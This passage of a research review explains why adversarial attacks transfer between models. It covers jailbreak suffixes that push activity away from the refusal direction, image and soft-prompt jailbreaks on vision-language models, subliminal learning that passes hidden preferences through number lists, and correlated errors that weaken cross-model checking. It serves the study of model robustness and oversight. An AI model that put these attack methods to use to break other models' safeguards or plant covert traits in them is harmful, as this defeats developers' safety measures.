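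Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for other causes in a footnote, and they welcomed the result in a reply published with Nakkiran's article. A new network also learns nothing from attacks that do not transfer, which fits their account of transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) recognizes both kinds of attack and uses the name "adversarial bugs" only for blind spots of one set of weights. The dispute matters less for shared exploits than its title suggests, because both sides found that the attacks that transfer are the ones that carry usable patterns.

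*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later questioned whether these patterns are informative in general. Li and colleagues point out that a meaningless mark can also predict a label if the two happen to occur together. They reasoned that a real feature should help a network however the network learns. The earlier experiments had all used supervised learning, in which the network learns from labelled examples. Li and colleagues added three methods that need no labels: matching altered copies of a picture, filling in missing patches and removing noise.

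Li and colleagues trained networks by all four methods, using images that held only robust features or only non-robust ones. In the worst case among the four methods, networks trained on robust features reached 79 percent of the accuracy achieved with ordinary images, compared with 31 percent for non-robust features. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of learning. This weakens the claim that networks are picking up something deep about cats, but not the explanation of transfer, because two networks that learn the same shortcut still share a weakness.

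### Measuring how alike two models are

Language models don't have a simple equivalent of the relabelling experiment, so researchers have compared their representations. A representation is the pattern of internal activity that encodes an input, written as a long list of numbers. Two models' lists may differ in length, so the numbers can't be compared directly. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared neighbours instead. For each prompt, they found the k other prompts with the closest representations in each model, then measured how much the two sets of neighbours overlapped.

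Here is a made-up case with four prompts and k = 1.

| Prompt | Nearest prompt in model 1 | Nearest prompt in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bake bread | Make pastry | Make pastry |
| Make pastry | Bake bread | Bake bread |
| Fix a bicycle | Repair a car | Repair a car |
| Repair a car | Fix a bicycle | Make pastry |

Each row gives one link per model. If G and G′ are the two models' sets of links, the similarity is

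|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

The models share three of their five distinct links, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless prompts and k = 100, and rarely saw a similarity above 0.5.

They then tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 10,329 adversarial inputs, made by applying 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. Every model answered each input ten times, and a judge model scored the answers for harmfulness. An input's strength on the source model was its average score, and it succeeded on the target model if the best of its ten answers there passed a threshold. The transfer score is the chance that an input that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than one that failed. A score of 0.5 would mean that an input's strength on the source doesn't help predict whether it succeeds on the target.

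Among the 380 pairs of models, counting each direction separately, no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also had high transfer scores, so similarity appears to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Two features of the study may make this result look stronger than it is. Angell and colleagues measured similarity at the layer that best predicted transfer. Also, 114 of the 380 pairs are of models from the same family, which may share training data, so similarity could partly be a proxy for belonging to the same family. However, when the researchers made models from different families more similar, transfer between them also rose, which is better evidence that similarity helps cause transfer.

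### Do models converge on one picture of the world?

The neighbour measure comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which also proposes a reason why unrelated models might become similar. It suggests that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of the world that produced the data. The name alludes to Plato's cave, where prisoners know real objects only by their shadows. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same things, so good models of either should organise those things similarly.

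Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that the most capable ones represented images in similar ways, while the weak ones varied. They also gave photographs from Wikipedia to image models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar corresponded to photographs that the image models represented as similar. They offer several reasons for this convergence. One is that each extra task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that would work for a general-purpose model. Another is that larger models can express more solutions, so they are more likely to find the best one.

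Some of this convergence came from how it was measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common similarity scores rise with model size even for unrelated networks. If a representation has d numbers and the test uses n inputs, the chance level of several popular scores grows roughly as d/n, so wider networks look more alike. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances at a high score.

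Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one model, which destroys any real correspondence, and measuring how high the score still went. After this correction, the trend towards overall similarity largely disappeared. Agreement about which inputs are neighbours remained, but not about the distances between them. The chance level for neighbour overlap is only k/(n − 1), or about 1 percent with Angell and colleagues' numbers, so their result doesn't depend on the inflated scores.

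*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes relations among inputs from exact distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that studies of convergence have disagreed because their measures require different kinds of agreement. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that matching scores may reflect a spurious correlation and don't establish that two networks represent the same thing.

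Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't straightforwardly predict shared errors, because models that converged on an accurate picture of the world should converge on right answers. To make the same errors, they would need to share either a distortion, such as a mistake repeated across the web, or a fault in how they use an accurate representation. For example, a jailbroken model may represent a request as harmful and still comply. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with similar representations of their inputs still differed in their reasoning.

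### The refusal direction

Ball and colleagues studied what happens inside a model between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. Their analysis uses the refusal direction, which is the model's average internal activity on harmful prompts minus its average activity on harmless ones:

v = mean(a_harmful) − mean(a_harmless)

Here, *a* is the list of activity values at one layer. Earlier research found that adding *v* to a model's activity makes it refuse harmless requests, while removing *v* suppresses refusals.

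Ball and colleagues produced 10,000 nonsense suffixes for each of four small open models, 100 for each of 100 forbidden requests. They tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, or 990,000 combinations per model. The best general predictor of success was how far a suffix pushed the model's activity away from the refusal direction. Taken alone, an extra standard deviation of push multiplied the odds of success by a factor ranging from about 4 in Llama 3.2 to 35 in Llama 2. With all the predictors combined, requests that strongly activated the refusal direction were harder to unlock on three of the four models. Movement in other directions had a smaller effect, which raised the odds of success on two models and lowered them on the other two.

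Similarity in meaning between two requests, such as both being about weapons, was a weak predictor of whether a suffix made for one would work on the other. It explained less than 5 percent of the variation in success on every model, while the measures of internal activity together explained between 19 and 69 percent.

These figures describe transfer from one request to another within a single model. Ball and colleagues analysed transfer between models for only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. For suffixes going from Llama to Qwen, push and the strength of the refusal signal again predicted success. In the opposite direction, so few suffixes worked that no clear predictor emerged. Push describes what a suffix does inside the target model, so it helps explain how the suffix succeeds, but not why one found on Llama has that effect on Qwen.

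### The same mistakes without an attacker

If models share weaknesses because they have learned the same things, they should also make the same mistakes on ordinary questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 349 models on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent at random.

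Random choice is a weak baseline, because a well-written question contains a tempting wrong answer. Other comparisons have similar problems. Some wrong option will always be the most popular, and if ten models guess at random among three wrong options, the favourite gets about 49 percent of the guesses on average. A similar baseline is needed to interpret *ADAGE* (2026), a test of how well models understand proverbs. It reports that more than half of the wrong answers fell on the most popular wrong option, even in Amharic, where models did little better than guess. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. The largest pattern beyond general skill came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single model.

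Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a better baseline. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were, then tested whether the pair agreed more often than those estimates predicted. They also measured how similar two models' replies to unrelated chat prompts were by comparing how well a program compressed the replies together and separately. On all ten benchmarks, pairs that wrote more alike shared more wrong answers, after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was modest, about 0.22, but it shows that some shared error depends on which two models are compared and not only on the question.

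Checking one model's answer against another's is less useful when the models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions.

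Correlations in forecasting errors are more dramatic but harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But forecasts can miss because an event was a surprise, which affects every forecaster at once. Two people who put every event at 50 percent would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. The human range also comes from earlier research, so it may not be comparable for these questions.

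Choosing models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both accept the same one is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

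The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce. If each model accepts a quarter of false claims, independent errors would coincide on 6.3 percent of those claims. A correlation of 0.36 raises the overlap to 13.0 percent, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 11.1 percent. Gorbett and colleagues found these average correlations within and across model families, respectively, using simple readouts of the internal activity of 15 open models. The measured rates of joint error were closer together, at 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them, because joint error also depends heavily on the accuracy of the individual models.

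### Telling the causes apart

Architecture makes models similar even before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports a similarity of 0.864 between language models with random parameters and 0.612 between trained ones, so training made them less similar. The study used one of the similarity scores that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated in wide networks, which may account for part of the higher figure. Models with similar activity may also make different errors. Li and colleagues give more direct evidence about attacks: their adversarial images transferred well among three different architectures, all trained with labels on the same photographs. A weakness in Go-playing programs also persisted after a change of architecture. A shared architecture can strengthen transfer, as it did between VGG-16 and VGG-19, but transfer doesn't require one.

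The clearest evidence about training method comes from the same experiment. Li and colleagues trained two networks of the same architecture on the same photographs, one with labels and the other by matching altered copies of a picture. Attacks transferred poorly between them, and the training method must be the reason, since the architecture and photographs were the same. The CLIP result fits this explanation, because the many encoders that a single pattern worked on had all learned by the same method. The evidence from language models is less clear, because the preference-trained models that resisted the 2023 suffixes also differed from the others in how much safety training they had.

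To isolate the effect of training data, researchers changed the data and kept everything else fixed. In experiments with handwritten digits and with photographs of scenes, the attacks became weaker but still partly worked. Shared data therefore explain some of the transfer, but the rest could still come from regularities found in any large collection of photographs.

Nobody can easily retrain a commercial chatbot on different text, so for language models the evidence about the role of training data is indirect. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) collected 12,000 answers about the world's writing systems from four families of models. All four assigned the same features to writing systems too often or too rarely, which the study attributes to the web text they all learned from. That is plausible, but all four also learned by predicting text, so the comparison can't separate the effect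 of the data from that of the training method.

Mistakes in the training data may survive training if they are consistent. Models usually prefer the right answer even when their training text contradicts itself. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) suggests that this is because scattered errors are hard to predict and therefore hard to learn, whereas a consistent set of errors follows a rule that a model can learn as easily as the truth. Two models trained on the same consistent errors would then both learn them.

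Models can also inherit errors and weaknesses from one another, as Vicuna may have done from ChatGPT. To reduce this effect, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared each of 130 models only with models from other developers, and still found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same trend after controlling for company and architecture. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6, but pairs that shared neither still agreed about 40 percent of the time.

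Faulty answer keys may partly explain why more accurate models share more errors. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as sharing an error, and this inflates the rate most for accurate models because they make few other errors. Comparing models from different companies doesn't rule out copying, since one company can train on another's outputs. Kim and colleagues found a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, and knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

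## Which attacks work on one model and no other?

Images built to make a chatbot break its rules rarely work on other chatbots. This is puzzling because altered images that fool one image classifier often fool others, and nonsense suffixes that jailbreak one language model sometimes jailbreak others. An image jailbreak uses the same kind of input as the classifier attacks to get the same result as the suffixes, so one might expect it to work across models too.

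### Images that jailbreak one model

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 models that answer questions about pictures. In these models, a vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small network called the connector converts the lists into a form a language model can use, and the language model writes the reply.

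Researchers adjusted the pixels of a single image until a model became more likely to give harmful answers to many forbidden requests. They attacked 30 models this way, one at a time, and succeeded on all of them. None of the images worked on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. The researchers then built images against groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight, in about as many steps as it took to jailbreak one, but failed on every model outside the group.

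The researchers found transfer only between models that had started from identical parts and differed in one detail of training. Another language model scored replies on whether they were both harmful and useful, and the attacked model scored about 87.5 percent. On three models trained with extra data, the attack image raised the score from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The image also worked on later versions of the attacked model, but less well the longer they had been trained. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40 percent, compared with about 30 percent without the attack. An image built against eight near-copies together was almost fully successful on a ninth.

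The image never transferred to a model trained in two stages, where developers first train the connector alone and then train it together with the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the attack fails because the first stage has already changed the connector by the time joint training begins.

They also suggest that an image may give the attacker too much freedom. A nonsense suffix of 20 word pieces has roughly 10^100 possible versions, while an image of the size they used has about 10^2,000,000. With so many options, a search can find an image that works on the attacked models without finding a weakness they share with others. A search with tighter limits might do better, and they don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible.

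### Two networks with rotated codes

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) later proposed a more general explanation. It argues that data-space attacks, which change the input, can transfer between networks, but that representation-space attacks, which change a network's internal activity directly, transfer only if the two networks encode their inputs in matching ways.

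Their mathematical model is a network that turns an input x into a code φ(x), a list of H numbers. The network multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network has code Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Q⁻¹w, where Q is a rotation. Applying the same rotation to two vectors doesn't change their dot product, so both networks give the same output for every input.

Here is a made-up case with H = 2, where the second network's code is the first one's after a quarter turn.

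| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Code for the original input | (2, 5) | (5, −2) |
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Code after a change to the input | (1, 5) | (5, −1) |
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Original code after adding (−1, 0) to it | (1, 5) | (4, −2) |
| Output | 1 | 2 |

The change to the input passes through each network's own encoding, so it lowers both outputs equally. An attack that adds (−1, 0) to the code changes network 1's output but has no effect on network 2's.

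In general, adding δ to the code changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). If the attacker can add a change of length ε at most, the strongest attack on the first network points along its weights, δ = εw/‖w‖. Dividing the effect on the second network by the effect on the first gives the transfer ratio:

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

Here θ is the angle between w and its rotated version. A ratio of 1 means all the harm carries over to the second network, and a negative ratio means the attack pushes that network away from the intended error.

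If Q is a random rotation, Qw is equally likely to point in any direction, and R behaves like one coordinate of a random list of length 1. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, so R² averages 1/H. For large H the values of R follow a bell curve around zero with a spread of 1/√H, and the average size of such a quantity is √(2/π) times its spread. The expected size of the ratio is therefore

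E|R| ≈ √(2/(πH))

Several language models in the study, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, use codes of 4,096 numbers. For H = 4096 the formula gives 0.0125, so about 1.2 percent of the harm carries over. Even this small effect is as likely to hinder the attacker as to help.

Gupta and colleagues describe the harm as falling exponentially with H, but the average falls much more slowly than that. Making the code four times as long only halves it. It is the chance of strong transfer that falls exponentially:

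P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

With 4,096 numbers, the chance that even a tenth of the effect carries over is less than three in a billion.

The argument explains the failure of representation-space attacks better than the success of data-space attacks. Data-space attacks transfer perfectly in the theoretical model because it assumes that the two networks agree on every input, including altered ones. Real networks can agree on ordinary photographs and still disagree on altered ones. For example, Nakkiran's attacks changed only pixels, yet they worked on one network and almost never on a newly trained one. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

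### Tests on real networks

In their first experiment, Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same design and photographs, varying only the random seed. They then searched for a single change that would make a network classify 20 pictures from one category as another. Changes to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers that had not been used to find them. Changes to a network's internal activity worked on that network but mostly failed on the others. Making these changes larger, or searching on more networks at once, did not help them transfer. Changes at the first layer did sometimes transfer, perhaps because the networks' codes have not diverged much by that layer.

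These classifiers were as alike as separately trained networks can be, which makes the internal attacks' failure to transfer more significant. The success of the pixel attacks is less impressive because each pixel could change much more than in the panda example, so some of the changes may have altered what the pictures showed.

For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts. A language model normally converts each piece of a word into a list of numbers. A soft prompt feeds in lists of numbers directly, including lists that no word would produce. They built soft prompts of 80 lists against eight models and tried each on other models that use lists of the same length. Most caused no increase in harmful replies from those models. Success on the source models varied greatly from run to run, which limits what the failures can show, but even the prompts that worked well on their source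 model did not transfer.

Soft prompts did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model that differed only in later training, often with no loss of strength. Gupta and colleagues compared the models' vectors for the same text using cosine similarity, which is 1 when vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was above 0.9 for every pair of these versions and below 0.05 for independently developed models.

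A second measure, CKA, compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another, so rotating a model's code does not affect the score. Some pairs of independently developed models scored as high as 0.99, as one would expect if they organised text in the same way but in rotated codes. That score is probably inflated, though, because it came from only 100 prompts and codes thousands of numbers long, and Gröger and colleagues found that such scores run high under those conditions.

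Two models could represent exactly the same inputs as similar, and an attack on one model's internal representations could still fail on the other. Similarity across model families is measured by neighbour overlap, which doesn't change when a model's representations are rotated. Gupta and colleagues suggest that convergence among large models might one day allow a single representation-space attack to work on many of them, but convergence by this measure wouldn't guarantee that.

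In their last set of experiments, Gupta and colleagues returned to models that read pictures. They built nonsense suffixes against two of 16 models at a time and tried them on the other 14, with no picture attached. Success ranged from 0 to 100 percent, sometimes within a single attack, as uneven as the transfer of text triggers between chatbots. Suffixes seemed to transfer better between models built on the same language model, while the vision encoder made little difference. Some of this transfer is therefore between near-copies. But image jailbreaks had failed to transfer between models from the same collection, including pairs with the same language model.

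They then skipped the vision encoder and the connector and adjusted the numbers that the connector would pass to the language model. These attacks did transfer, which suggests that the connector makes an image jailbreak specific to one model. A later version of the work, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, adds that text enters through a shared tokenizer, which splits it into standard pieces, while each model learns its own way to convert pictures. The same change to a picture can therefore reach two language models as changes at right angles to each other.

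Some images do transfer. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) built an image using one model and tested it on five others. With the attack, an average of 52 percent of requests from one test set succeeded, compared with 6 percent without it. On a second set, the rate rose from 41 to 71 percent. Part of the effect came from rewording the requests. On the first set, rewording alone succeeded 25 percent of the time on four of the five models, and adding the image raised this to 58 percent.

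The finished image contained shapes resembling letters, and Cui and colleagues think it worked on many models because they have learned to read text in pictures. If so, whether an image transfers like a data-space attack depends on whether it contains a pattern that many models interpret in the same way or static tuned to one connector.

### Arguments and brain implants

Gupta and colleagues liken a picture fed to one of these models to an implant in a human brain. The language model learned from text, and the connector added later produces activity in the model that may not correspond to any sentence. They suggest that a picture is more like direct stimulation of the language model than like its usual data, which is text.

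The comparison suggests that people are more likely to share a weakness to an argument than to a finely tuned pattern of stimulation. Anyone who knows the language can understand an argument, and each listener's brain converts the words into its own pattern of activity. Two people may represent "most experts agree" with quite different patterns of firing and still draw the same mistaken conclusion from it. Stimulation designed around one person's neurons skips that conversion, so there is little reason to expect it to cause the same error in someone whose neurons encode things differently.

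This is an analogy, and Gupta and colleagues did no experiments on brains. Human brains have far more in common with each other than two randomly rotated networks do. For example, stimulating the visual cortex makes most people see flashes of light, because that region does the same job in nearly everyone.

The argument also applies only to changes that depend on a particular direction in the code. In the rotation model, halving every number in both codes would halve both outputs, whatever the rotation. Alcohol is a rough human parallel, since it acts directly on the brain and impairs almost everyone's judgement without being tailored to anyone's neurons.

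Attacks written as text don't always transfer either. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that jailbreaks asking a model to play a character transferred far more often than requests written in cipher. A cipher works only on a model that can decode it. Similarly, an argument that depends on one person's private memories might persuade only that person.

### Hidden preferences in lists of numbers

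Even plain text can carry a signal that affects mainly one model. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
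2. Discard any answer that contains something other than numbers in the right format.
3. Train a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

If the student began as a copy of the same model, it often names cats. The numbers change the student's parameters through training, so they are not an adversarial example in the usual sense, which misleads a model when it reads the input. But they show that the same text can strongly affect one model and have little effect on another.

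Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason for this. Under certain conditions, training a student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs also moves it towards the teacher in other respects, but this is guaranteed only if the two start from the same parameters.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect to a direction in the model's internal activity. They found this direction by subtracting the teacher's average activity under a neutral instruction from its average activity under the instruction to love an animal. Removing the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the effect, and adding it to a teacher with no such instruction produced the effect. During training, the student acquired a closely matching direction.

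Subliminal learning is connected to the rotation argument because the direction for cats has different side effects on numbers in different models. The direction affects which numbers the teacher writes, in ways that depend on how that model encodes information. A copy of the teacher can reproduce those numbers by learning the same direction, which also makes it favour cats. When Blank and colleagues added directions taken from OLMo to OLMo's own activity, it became worse at predicting the numbers written by Qwen, another model with the same trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that adding random noise to the parameters that teacher and student share made subliminal learning stronger, which is further evidence that accidental features of the parameters are involved.

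Subliminal learning is much stronger when the teacher and student start from the same model, but it can occur when they don't. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists, written by a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. After training, the Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

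In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the starting point and the training data separately, using small Pythia models. They counted a run as transfer if the student became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any student trained on neutral numbers. The last column gives the median gain in probability among those runs, in percentage points.

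| Teacher and student | Runs showing transfer (%) | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same random start, different order of training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different start, same order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different start and order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

Among OLMo models, attacks transferred slightly more often when the models shared training text but not a random start (48 percent of runs) than when they shared a start but not the text (37 percent). A shared start is therefore one way for two models to develop similar codes, and shared data may be another.

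Tang and colleagues found broader transfer when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. But those probabilities include the one for "bear" itself. In related tests that used only the teacher's ten most likely words, removing animal names from the comparison greatly weakened the effect and nearly eliminated it between a small Pythia model and a larger one.

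The signal in the numbers can be fragile even within one model. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher told to love wolves. The student named wolves in 50 percent of answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but in only 13 percent when the test used none, compared with 9 percent before training. The effect vanished when they trained all of the model's parameters instead of a small add-on, though Tang and colleagues did see it when they trained all of Pythia's parameters.

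*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reviews earlier studies in which traits passed between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. The experimenters filtered both, but prose can still hint at a preference after every explicit mention is removed. A model from another family can pick up the hint because it has learned what the words mean.

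## Do images made to fool machines also mislead people?

Some of these images do mislead people, but usually only a little. People who look at the altered panda still see a panda, so researchers long assumed that human vision was immune. But the static might make the animal look very slightly more like a gibbon without changing what anyone would call it, and asking people to name the animal wouldn't reveal this. Most experimenters design the attack against neural networks and then look for small effects on people.

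### A glimpse of an altered photograph

Elsayed and colleagues wanted attacks that would transfer as widely as possible, so they built each one on ten image classifiers at once. Write F₁(y | X) for the probability that the first network gives to label y for image X, and so on up to F₁₀. The attack adjusts the image to raise the geometric mean of the ten probabilities for the wrong label, which is proportional to

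P(y | X) ∝ ( F₁(y | X) · F₂(y | X) · … · F₁₀(y | X) )^(1/10)

A geometric mean stays low if even one network gives the wrong label a very low probability. If two networks give the wrong label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, their ordinary average is 0.45 but their geometric mean is only 0.03. The attack therefore has to find a change that works on all the networks. The researchers also put a filter in front of the networks that blurs the picture away from the centre, as the eye does, to make the attack less likely to use detail that people cannot see. No colour value changed by more than 32 levels out of 255, about 18 times the limit for the panda.

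Thirty-eight people then saw each photograph for roughly 70 milliseconds and pressed a button to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". Other rounds used spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. People make mistakes at that speed even on unaltered photographs, so a small influence can show up as a change in accuracy. The brain also has little time to use its feedback connections, which the networks lack.

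People might do worse on altered photographs just because the added patterns make the pictures less clear. To test this, the experimenters turned each pattern upside down before adding it to its photograph. A flipped pattern has the same strength and contrast, but its parts no longer line up with the parts of the animal. On two networks not used to build the attack, the original patterns succeeded on 57 to 89 percent of images, while the flipped ones succeeded on at most 1.5 percent. If people make more errors with the original pattern than with the flipped one, the extra errors must come from how the pattern fits the picture.

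Most participants were less accurate with the original patterns than with the flipped ones: 22 of the 35 who judged cats and dogs, 16 of the 24 who judged spiders and snakes, and 23 of the 32 who judged vegetables. In a further test, the picture showed something that matched neither button but had been altered towards one of the two options, and people chose that option more often than chance in all three groups. This is better evidence that the pattern pushes people towards a particular answer, since merely degrading the picture would not favour either button.

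With unlimited time, people generally still gave the original label. Elsayed and colleagues argue from this that the altered picture of a cat was still a picture of a cat, so the hurried viewers had made a real mistake. To explain why time matters, they suggest that feedback in the brain may make people more robust, or that people with time to look may have different weaknesses, which attacks built on networks without feedback cannot find.

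In *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, Harding, Rajivan and colleagues let 600 people take as long as they liked to read handwritten digits. One attack, which altered a limited set of pixels, lowered their accuracy from 96.8 to 94.2 percent. The panda method, which altered the digits more than five times as much in total, lowered it from 97.8 to 82.7 percent. Smudging alone could explain this larger drop, because the study compared the altered digits with clean ones and not with digits altered by flipped patterns. People also rarely shared the network's specific error. When they saw an altered digit beside an ordinary example of the number the network had mistaken it for, they correctly said the two were different 99.7 percent of the time for the first attack and 94.8 percent for the second.

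### Choosing between two altered copies

Much of the same team returned to the question in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). In the first experiment, 38 people saw the images briefly, and their error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the original patterns than with flipped ones. The number of participants for each of the three category pairs is the same as in the 2018 experiment, so this appears to be a reanalysis of that experiment, not a replication.

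Veerabadran and colleagues list several weaknesses in the earlier experiment. The changes to the pictures were large by the standards of the field. With only two buttons, a person who thought the altered dog looked like a fox could not report it. The original pattern might also hide the parts of the picture that distinguish a dog from a cat, while the flipped pattern covers less important parts. When they ran the cat and dog test again with no time limit, people still made errors on 13.5 percent of the altered pictures and 8.9 percent of the flipped controls, so the pattern hiding those parts may explain some of the effect.

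Their next three experiments avoid these problems by showing two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, for as long as the viewer wants. The viewer chooses the copy that looks more like a named thing. The table gives an example of each test and the 95 percent confidence interval for how far choices differed from an even split, in percentage points.

| People | First copy | Second copy | Question | Shift |
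|---|---|---|---|---|
| 389 | Cat, altered to look more like a cat to networks | Same cat, altered to look less like one | Which is more like a cat? | 3 to 5 |
| 396 | Omelette, altered towards "cat" | Same omelette, same pattern flipped left to right | Which is more like a cat? | 5 to 7 |
| 389 | Omelette, altered towards "cat" | Same omelette, altered towards "truck" | Which is more like a cat? (or a truck) | 5 to 7 |

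A forced choice can reveal an effect that goes unnoticed in ordinary viewing. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the photograph gives a viewer 100 units of evidence for "omelette" and the pattern adds one unit for "cat". A viewer asked to name the picture will say "omelette" every time. But if the viewer has to pick the more catlike of two copies, the 100 units don't help, because both copies contain them. The one unit for "cat" can then tip a choice that would otherwise be a coin toss.

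None of the three tests is convincing alone. In the first, the pattern might make a cat look more catlike just by sharpening the picture. In the second, the original pattern distorts the photograph more visibly than the flipped one, and viewers might choose the more distorted copy, although a further control suggested that they didn't. The third rules out both explanations, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on whether they were asked about cats or trucks. But asking which omelette looks more like a cat is strange, and people may interpret the question differently.

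The largest change to any colour value ranged from 2 to 16 levels. The bias grew with the size of the change, but it was detectable even at 2 levels, close to the panda's limit. People made few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single altered pictures, even at 16 levels. So the patterns changed which copy people thought looked more like a cat, but hardly ever what they thought the picture showed. These results are good evidence that people and networks are sensitive to the same patterns. They do not yet show an exploit, because an exploit has to lead to a wrong answer, and there is no independent right answer about which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

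### What people and networks both pick up

The same study compared two kinds of network to see which features matter. Convolutional networks pass the same small filters over every part of a picture, a design inspired by the visual cortex. Self-attention networks cut the picture into patches and relate each patch to all the others, which has no such biological basis. If people responded to these attacks because their brains are built like the networks, the convolutional attacks should have worked better. People followed the convolutional attack 51.5 percent of the time and the self-attention attack 52.5 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When people saw both attacks on the same photograph side by side, they clearly preferred the self-attention version as the better likeness.

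Veerabadran and colleagues suspect that shape is the reason. People recognise things mainly by shape, while networks tend to rely more on texture. On a standard test that pits shape against texture, the self-attention network classified images by shape 46.9 percent of the time and the convolutional one 41.7 percent. The self-attention network's attacks also contained more edges, and viewers tended to prefer the copy with stronger edges, though the correlation was weak (0.16). Two networks can also differ in many ways besides their use of shape.

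They conclude more broadly that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images that involve many pixels at once, such as the way contours continue across a scene. This would explain why images altered to fool networks of quite different designs can also influence people. It also fits the theory that attacks transfer between networks because they exploit faint patterns that really do predict the label, since people and networks learn from the same visual world and could both pick up such patterns.

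### Can people guess what the machine saw?

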